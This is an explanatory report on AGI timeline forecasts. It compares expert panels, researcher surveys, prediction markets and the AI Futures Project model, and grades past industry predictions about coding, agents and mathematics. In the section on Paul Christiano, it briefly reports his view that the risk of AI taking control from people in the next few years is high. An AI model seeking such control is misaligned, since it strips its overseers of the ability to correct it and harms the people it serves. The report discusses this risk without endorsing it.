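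It would be easy to conclude that the experts see a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050. But 2050 is the halfway point only of the futures in which AGI arrives this century, and the experts put one future in five outside that group. The chance by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or about 40 percent

The experts' even-odds date is later than 2050. For the overall probability to reach 50 percent, the conditional forecast has to reach 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5 percent. If the experts spread the second half of that forecast evenly between 2050 and 2100, it would reach 62.5 percent in about 2062. They probably put more of it in the earlier decades, so the even-odds date is likely to be somewhat sooner. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly the median of each person's own product.

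The question is also about what the panel will say. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel won't call it AGI until 2045 should answer 2045. This kind of question is easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid path. The institute first described this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress and changed the wording after readers objected.

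*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the panel's first results and found that most of its forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting. For example, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, so if Alpöge and Claude's proof holds up, that has already happened.

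### AI researchers: 2042, as of two years ago

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. The 1,580 researchers who answered its latest survey gave a median date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence. The survey was published in September 2026, but it is a poor guide to what researchers think now because AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 and before most programmers had used an AI agent.

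The trend is more informative than any single median. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the third survey it was 2042.

In its earlier surveys, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and asked others for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. It fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. Both versions ask about the same belief, so they should produce the same date, but Sarma and colleagues report that differences in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. This suggests that many researchers don't have a settled forecast and work out a date when asked.

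### Metaculus: 2028 or 2032

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and update their forecasts as often as they like. The site combines the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. On 26 July 2026, the central date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900.

Both questions define general AI by a list of tests. For the harder one, a single system has to pass a long conversation test against expert judges, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and control a robot that assembles a model car. Anyone can check the results, which is an advantage over companies' definitions. But a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most people's jobs, and one that can do most office jobs could fail because it can't build the car.

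According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), Metaculus forecasters in early 2026 gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. In 2020, the same community had put AGI about 50 years away.

TechBullion also reports prices from two betting markets. In January 2026, Kalshi bettors put the chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030 at 40 percent, and Polymarket bettors put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9 percent. These figures may be unreliable, because the article wrongly gives 2040 as the median of the 2023 researcher survey. The prices also partly reflect bettors' guesses about what each market will count as AGI.

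### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project simulates AI progress as a loop. AI helps researchers write code, so they run experiments sooner and find better training methods, which produce more capable AI. The model follows this loop through three milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
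- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the best human ones without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it can automate all white-collar work.

The model's dates moved later, then earlier again. The December 2025 version put the Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, about four years later than the group's previous model, according to the Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026). He attributes the delay to an allowance for physical limits such as electricity and chip supply. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1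 2026 Timelines Update*).

Part of that change came from Kokotajlo's judgement of how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need on METR's measure, which the model relied on at the time. He lowered his requirement from three years to one year at 80 percent reliability because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated that the horizon doubles every four months. If that rate stayed constant, the horizon would triple in a little over six months, so the lower requirement alone would account for about six months of the change.

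In August the authors added a method that they preferred. It uses the *coding uplift*, the number of times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is *u* today, has to reach *U*, and the extra part doubles every *d* months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months

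Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The amount of uplift above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The present uplift is the weak point in Kokotajlo's forecast. METR found in a trial that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic employees reported an average uplift of 4, which may be an overestimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) discusses both results. The table shows what each would imply with Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged.

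| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's trial | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's trial | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today is therefore enough to move the forecast by more than two and a half years.

The authors then adjusted the model's results using their own judgement. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

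| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three men work together and use the same model. Their early dates for the Automated Coder are within five months of each other, but their late dates are 40 years apart because they disagree about how long it might take if the trend doesn't hold.

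### The November 2026 shift

On 10 November the AI Futures Project published much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

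Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

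They estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The existing model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
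| Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

*Research taste* is the ability to choose experiments worth running and draw the right lessons from them. The straight-line method is the most persuasive of these methods, because it gives a date in 2027 without assuming that AI will speed up research any further. If automation speeds it up, the date should be earlier. Davidson's model applies only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips.

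The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on self-reports from Anthropic and its staff. If the estimate and the self-reports are too high, most of the dates are too early.

The February date also depends on an old model that had just failed to predict the present, and the forecasters could not say with confidence why it had failed. To get the date, they ran that model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. For Kokotajlo's version, that meant discarding more than 96 percent of them, leaving only the most extreme. The date moved later when they required the simulations to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May. They have not adopted February as their forecast.

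Zvi Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but too large. He wrote on his blog, thezvi, that the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat under 50 percent, but that he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless developers had slowed down. He also asked why METR's report had changed so many minds when it mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI employees had been saying for months. That is a good objection to the size of the change, but the report still added some evidence. Before November, a reader could reasonably suspect the employees of exaggerating, and now outsiders who had seen internal data were mostly confirming their claims.

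### Paul Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar forecast in an interview the same month. He said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year, by November 2027, if development continued without slowing (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he means AI much better than people at almost everything.

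In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the text of three public lectures, Christiano (2026) considers the risk of AI taking control from people high over the next three years. For the coming year alone, he thinks it is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He doesn't have a model like the AI Futures Project's, and he says any number for this risk is a subjective opinion, since there are no similar past events to count.

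His two main reasons for expecting such fast progress are METR's report on Anthropic and the progress in mathematics, where, by his account, AI produced more advances in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if AI made a similar leap in machine learning, which also depends on mathematics and code. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he acknowledged that machine learning is messier and that researchers have to wait for computing power. Checking a proof takes very little computing power, but a new training method may have to run on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works. The leap in mathematics therefore shows that sudden progress is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how fast AI research could go.

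Christiano is independent only in a limited sense. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, though he says he speaks only for himself. He may have information from this position that other forecasters lack. The position gives him no obvious reason to exaggerate, because he is asking the companies to slow down.

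### Company and independent dates side by side

The table lists the milestones in rough order of difficulty. A cell is empty where nobody on that side has given a date for a similar milestone.

| Milestone | Company leaders | Independent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Passes Metaculus's easier set of tests | | August 2028 (Metaculus) |
| Replaces a company's software engineers | | November 2027 to January 2030 (medians of three AI Futures authors, August) |
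| Does the cognitive tasks people typically can | About 65% before 2028 (Legg) | |
| Carries out AI research on its own | March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | |
| Passes Metaculus's harder set of tests, including robotics | | October 2032 (Metaculus) |
| Can develop better AI without human researchers | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark) | Likely in 2027 (AI Futures) |
| Beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work | | About 40% by 2050 (LEAP) |
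| Matches or beats the top experts in most or all cognitive fields | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 (Amodei) | 35–65% before 2028 (AI Futures) |
| Has every cognitive ability people have shown | October 2028 to October 2029 (Hassabis) | |
| Outperforms people at every task | | 2042 (AI Impacts, surveyed in 2024) |
| Is much better than people at almost everything | | About one in three by November 2027 (Christiano) |
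| Exceeds the sum of human intelligence | About mid-2031 (Musk) | |

Altman's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 isn't in the table because he gave no threshold beyond his own opinion. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* also doesn't define AGI in its last prediction for the next 12 months, which is simply "AGI 2027".

Only two rows have dates on both sides, and in both the milestones match only approximately. Clark predicted that AI would actually build its successor without people, while AI Futures predicted that AI would be able to replace researchers. Amodei's "powerful AI" has to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, whereas the AI Futures milestone covers virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's target is in a row of its own because the company hasn't said how good its automated researcher must be. Altman has said that OpenAI might completely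 fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

In both of those rows, the AI Futures Project expects progress about as fast as the company leaders do, or faster. It gives even odds that AI will match top experts by the end of 2027, the middle of Amodei's window. The independent groups differ from each other much more than the AI Futures Project differs from the company leaders. LEAP's experts don't reach even odds until after 2050, more than 22 years later than the AI Futures Project.

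Amodei is also much more confident than LEAP's median expert. In an interview discussed by thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he gave a 90 percent chance that his "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years, or by 2036. LEAP's median expert gives a lower probability that most of the panel will recognise AGI by 2100.

### Why independent forecasters disagree

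Different definitions explain some of the gaps. Metaculus forecasters put four years between the site's two questions, while in the 2023 researcher survey the gap between high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour was 69 years. Slow adoption and regulation could account for some of those 69 years, but the blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AGI could shorten the delay by handling its own adoption, such as by connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff. The researchers' date for full automation also moved by 48 years between two surveys held a year apart, so few of them can have had a firm view about it.

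Definitions can't explain the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project, however. LEAP's definition requires AI to beat a professional in the top tenth, which is easier than matching the best experts in the world. On skill alone, LEAP's date should therefore be earlier, yet it is much later. LEAP's cost limit and its requirement that panelists agree would add some delay, but they would have to add more than two decades to account for the whole gap, which is hard to believe when the panel can judge the AI's work for itself.

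The timing of the surveys matters more. LEAP's experts answered in the spring, half a year before METR's report and the autumn's results in mathematics. Between August and November, Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher about three years earlier, and LEAP's experts may have changed their minds too. In the researcher surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence, the milestone closest to LEAP's AGI, once moved by 13 years. If LEAP's conditional median became earlier by that much, it would still be 2037, about a decade after the AI Futures date. New evidence since the spring could explain perhaps half of the gap, but probably not all.

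The rest depends on who answers. Whether they are experts or superforecasters doesn't seem to matter much, since the two groups' conditional medians were only three years apart, although Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had. Selection may matter more, because people who already believe that AI could soon transform the world are more likely to spend years modelling it. A group like the AI Futures Project will therefore tend to predict early dates. A broad panel has the opposite weakness, because many of its members follow the newest systems less closely and may base their forecasts on how slowly other technologies spread.

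People also disagree when they have the same information. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues report that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI. One likely reason is that today's measurements don't show what will happen once AI does most of the research. From the same measurements, someone who expects each improvement to speed up the next can predict that AI will match top experts in a year or two, while someone who expects slow experiments and scarce chips to hold research back can predict that it will take decades.

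## How past predictions turned out

Many earlier predictions by forecasters who disagree about the next few years can now be checked. Leaders of AI companies mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, while superforecasters, academic researchers and the public mostly predicted slower progress. In programming and mathematics, the leaders were usually off by months. If this year's proofs hold up, the AI researchers in one large survey were off by almost three decades on mathematics.

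### Ten claims from the industry

In the table, a claim succeeds only if the event happened by the last day of the stated period, counted from when the speaker made the claim. Each claim is read as an ordinary listener would have understood it at the time, even if a later reading would be easier to satisfy. A late event counts as a miss, and the last column records what happened later. The State of AI Report, which grades its own forecasts every year, is equally strict about dates and argues that a prediction is only a forecast if it can be proved wrong by a set date.

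| Speaker and date | Original wording | Deadline | Grade | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Missed | Not yet |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | Musk declared superintelligence in November 2026, but others dispute it |
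| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Missed | Many programmers used agents in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, April 2025 | AI employees will start working inside companies within a year (paraphrase) | April 2026 | Unsettled | – |
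| Mark Zuckerberg, April 2025 | In 12 to 18 months, "most of the code that's going toward these efforts is written by AI" | October 2026 | Unsettled | – |
| Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, July 2025 | "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based" | July 2026 | Narrowly missed | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic researcher, 2025 | "Models will be able to autonomously work for full days" by mid-2026 | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% success | – |
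| OpenAI, 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Met, if the results hold up | – |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 (target) | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measure | – |

Five of the ten missed their deadlines, three met them and two remain unsettled.

Hinton's prediction about radiologists is the clearest miss. He said people should stop training them, but their number in the United States rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

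Altman's claim is harder to grade because he said it "may" happen, which allows for any outcome. The Ledger counts it as a miss, which is fair for most companies. But a few programmers had handed over all their coding to AI before the year ended. In late January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said he hadn't written any code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

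Clinton expected companies to give AI workers their own memories, roles and passwords. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be Tearing Through the Business World* (2026) calls this "dead wrong", mainly because agents were unreliable and had caused security failures. But a careless company can still give an unreliable agent a password, so these problems don't show that the prediction failed. Judging it would require a count of the companies that had set up AI workers this way by April 2026, and that count is missing.

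Zuckerberg was talking about projects inside Meta, so only Meta has the figures. In July 2026 he complained that agents had progressed more slowly than he expected, but AI could still have been writing most of the code for those projects.

Whether Schrittwieser was right depends on how reliable the work has to be. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks, but only half the time. In April, the best model could do three-hour tasks with an 80 percent success rate, so his forecast would be wrong if it required a dependable day's work.

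OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries now looks too modest. The research intern prediction is weaker evidence of good forecasting, because OpenAI set the target, chose the measure and announced the result. Outsiders could test OpenAI's claim by giving the system experiments OpenAI had never seen and counting how often a person had to step in.

### Amodei's 90 percent

Amodei's forecast about code has caused more argument than any other on the list. He made it at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, while answering a question about jobs. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he adds that within a year AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". He then says programmers would still have to decide what an app is for, how to design it and whether it is secure, and that they would be more productive for as long as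 those tasks were left to them. So he wasn't predicting that nine in ten programmers would lose their jobs.

But he didn't say whose code he meant, or how to count it. The main readings give very different results.

| Reading | AI's share | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | About 40% | Autumn 2025 |
| All code that reaches finished products | 20–25% | Autumn 2025 |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% | October 2025 |
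| Code merged by some Anthropic teams | About 90% | October 2025 |
| Any useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | October 2025 |
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase, company figure | Over 80% | May 2026 |

The first two estimates come from Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot. The Information asked it to assess the prediction, and it gave Amodei an F, citing industry surveys. A chatbot's reading of surveys is rough evidence, but 40 percent is so far below 90 that even a large error would not change the verdict.

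The October estimates for Anthropic come from Ryan Greenblatt's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research. He based them on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He thought only a minority of teams were at 90 percent. He also thought most people would take the forecast to mean merged code, which colleagues might use or the company might release. On that reading, Amodei's forecast was wrong by a wide margin even at his own company.

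Amodei has defended the forecast several times. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. A month later he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code there, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported his first answer to Benioff.

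In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said of his prediction, "That happened, at least at some places". He called it a "very weak criterion" and listed a series of harder ones: AI writes all the code, AI does 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, AI does all of today's tasks, and finally companies need 90 percent fewer engineers. He was right that people often confuse these. But he also said he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, when he had actually made it eleven months earlier. His dating would move the six-month deadline from September to November or December 2025.

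Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. A forecast of three to six months implies a middle estimate of about four and a half months, and perhaps a 65 percent chance of success within six. Amodei therefore gave about 35 percent to what actually happened. Someone who had given it 75 percent would have done better by

log₂(0.75 / 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

A one-bit difference between two forecasts means that one assigned the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. A single miss of that size is modest evidence against a forecaster, but several independent ones would add up quickly.

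In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of "90% or more". According to a footnote, their estimate is higher because it includes scripts and experimental code, while the published figure counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The remaining lines also include some that ordinary software generated. If the published share was exactly 80 percent, untraced Claude code and automatically generated lines would together have to make up a little over half of the remaining 20 percent for Claude's share, excluding the automatic lines, to reach 90 percent.

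The forecast had therefore nearly, and perhaps fully, come true at Anthropic 14 months after Amodei made it and eight months after its deadline. Greenblatt had guessed in October that it would take 9 to 15 months. The blogger John Gruber, a sceptic, had expected the forecast to look laughable on its anniversary. He concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but that the claim might well hold for lines of code.

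Lines of code, however, are a poor measure of what AI contributes. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) suggests two possible reasons: AI writes longer code for the same job, and it produces a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. An engineer who produced 20 times as much code, with each line worth 5 percent as much, would be no more productive than before.

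### Outside forecasters expected too little

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 comparison shows errors in the other direction. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could check his own formal forecasts as well as those of others. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming contest problems.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
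|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
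| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests, but his forecasts were still much too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of rising test scores as points added rather than as doublings. If a model's score has risen from 2 to 4 percent, two more doublings would take it to 16 percent, while two more gains of two points would take it to only 8.

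Most outsiders expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far their caution has been right. Todd also thinks he may have been too optimistic about revenue, and he probably was. His median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, while OpenAI's latest run rate and Anthropic's third-quarter pace add up to about $118 billion.

He made his comparison in October, which slightly favours his conclusion. By then, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but one that looked too high still had two months to come true. This can't explain gaps as large as the one for LiveCodeBench Pro, where models more than doubled Todd's figure a year early.

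*AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme when it appeared in April 2025, was one of the more accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison. Its authors estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in their scenario. If that pace continued, the superhuman coder they predicted for March 2027 would arrive between about May and December 2027. They were too cautious about revenue. They expected the largest AI company to have a revenue run rate of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

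*AI 2027* was graded by its own writers, though, and the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the scenario is doing much worse. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on the work AI does inside OpenAI and finds that the length of the real research tasks it completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted. The two assessments could both be right if AI has kept pace on tests and in sales but fallen behind in everyday research. That would be a serious failure for the scenario, which is about AI taking over AI research.

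### The mathematics of 2026

Outside forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. In December 2024, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of this by December 2027. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction of AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy".

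OpenAI and a researcher at Anthropic have since claimed two of the seven prize problems. The status of each claim differs.

| | Navier–Stokes problem | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 8 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Source of the proof | An unreleased OpenAI system | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude |
| Proof in computer-checkable form | Yes | Yes |
| Independent check of that proof | None reported by 10 September | Yes, from 21 November |
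| Full peer review | No | No |
| Accepted by the Clay Mathematics Institute | No | No |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours rewriting it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

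A Lean check confirms that each line of a proof follows from the ones before it, down to the basic axioms, but not that the statement proved is the one mathematicians care about. Somebody has to read the definitions and make sure that "smooth" or "fluid" means the same thing in the code as in the original problem. When Anthropic posted a Lean proof of another conjecture on 23 November, it acknowledged that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statement matched the ordinary one.

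People have done more of that reading for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's first version was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library confirmed the statement and the proof, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran separate checks. Other mathematicians have since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) gives this account, relying partly on Wikipedia for the checks.

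The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each problem, still lists the Riemann hypothesis as open. The listing is weak evidence about whether the proof is sound, because the institute waits at least two years after publication before considering a prize. For Navier–Stokes, Quanta Magazine's headline *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) was more definite than the public record that week. In late October, Todd still described the result as awaiting formal validation, which he said could take several years.

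The Riemann proof is now the safer of the two to rely on, but the Navier–Stokes result is more relevant to the researchers' forecast, which was about what AI would solve. Alpöge was a partner in the Riemann proof. For Navier–Stokes, people at OpenAI chose the problem and set the agents to work, which found the proof. If that proof stands, AI took 21 months to do what the median researcher expected to take about 29 years. If both proofs fail, the survey's median could still be right, though by Todd's account AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

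One premature forecast was much closer, missing by less than a year. In 2024 the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. jessicata correctly marks this as false.

### Whether "six months" means six to eighteen

Todd suggests a correction for company leaders' predictions. He writes that a reader would have done "pretty well" by assuming that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to eighteen months. That means multiplying the stated time by one to three. The table tests this on the claims with a clear starting date, using the upper end of any predicted range.

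| Claim | Months predicted | Months taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser: AI works a full day (50% success) | 9 | About 5 | 0.5 |
| Schmidt: AI mathematicians | 12 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Amodei: 90% of code, at Anthropic only | 6 | About 14 | 2.3 |
| Musk: smarter than any person | 22 | Over 32 | Over 1.5 |
| Hinton: better than radiologists | 60 | Over 120 | Over 2 |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 20 | Over 91 | Over 4.5 |

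The rule works for Schmidt's prediction if the Navier–Stokes proof counts, and for Amodei's if "over 80 percent" is close enough. Schrittwieser's prediction needed no correction. The rule fails badly for Musk's robotaxi predictions, which also depended on factories and permission from regulators.

It is also unclear how to apply the rule to longer forecasts, because a delay from six months to eighteen could mean either tripling the time or adding a year. OpenAI gave itself 29 months to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Tripling that time would move the date to January 2033, while adding a year would move it to March 2029. The claims about radiologists and robotaxis slipped by far more than a year, but neither was about software alone. Musk's claim about AI smarter than any person is less than a year late so far, which is too short a delay to show which version fits better.

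There are other reasons to treat the rule as a rough guide. jessicata found that most of the predictions about 2025 on her list were too optimistic, but warned that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect impressive progress. People who correctly expected an ordinary year seldom get onto such a list. Todd's panel data avoid this problem, because everyone on the panel answered the same questions, and they show forecasters underestimating progress instead.

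The samples are also small. AI Forecast Ledger has settled five forecasts and counts one as correct. Even if those five were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 1 and 72 percent. The State of AI Report has a longer record. Of its 69 forecasts since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Its team found that most misses got the timing wrong rather than the direction, so company leaders aren't unusual in that respect.

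The results aren't independent either, because Amodei's forecast about code, Schmidt's about mathematicians and Todd's about two benchmarks all depended partly on training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. If that kind of training had stalled in 2025, the leaders' forecasts would look much less accurate today and the superforecasters' much more accurate.

Finally, the people who grade forecasts usually have views of their own. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and his comparison supports that view. Futurism is openly hostile to the AI companies. The Ledger uses two AI models to check its verdicts, but this check can't fix a badly framed question. The one forecast it counts as a success is Eliezer Yudkowsky's that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In his bet with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky had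 said only that the chance was at least 16 percent, not that it was likely.

### Why company leaders might predict early dates

Leaders may be predicting early dates because they benefit from doing so. A company that seems two years from human-level AI can raise more money than one that seems twenty years away, and can hire engineers who want to be there when it happens. Marcus argues in *Promises are cheap* that executives lose nothing by making such promises, and that Tesla's shares trade at nearly 400 times its earnings because Musk is so good at making them.

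Executives can also replace a failed date with a new one before many people notice. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, Marcus accuses Amodei of this over an August 2023 interview, which he reads as predicting AGI in two to three years, but the accusation fits Musk's dates for driverless cars much better. Amodei was describing a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and he said only that it "could" arrive in that time. By 2026 that was a fair description of the best chatbots.

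The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* points out that both men began to sound more hopeful about jobs while their companies were preparing to sell shares. Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs would have gone by then. The timing is suspicious because share listings give executives a reason to change their tone. But the evidence had also changed, since the Yale Budget Lab had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. By June, still five months before Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei was again warning that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology.

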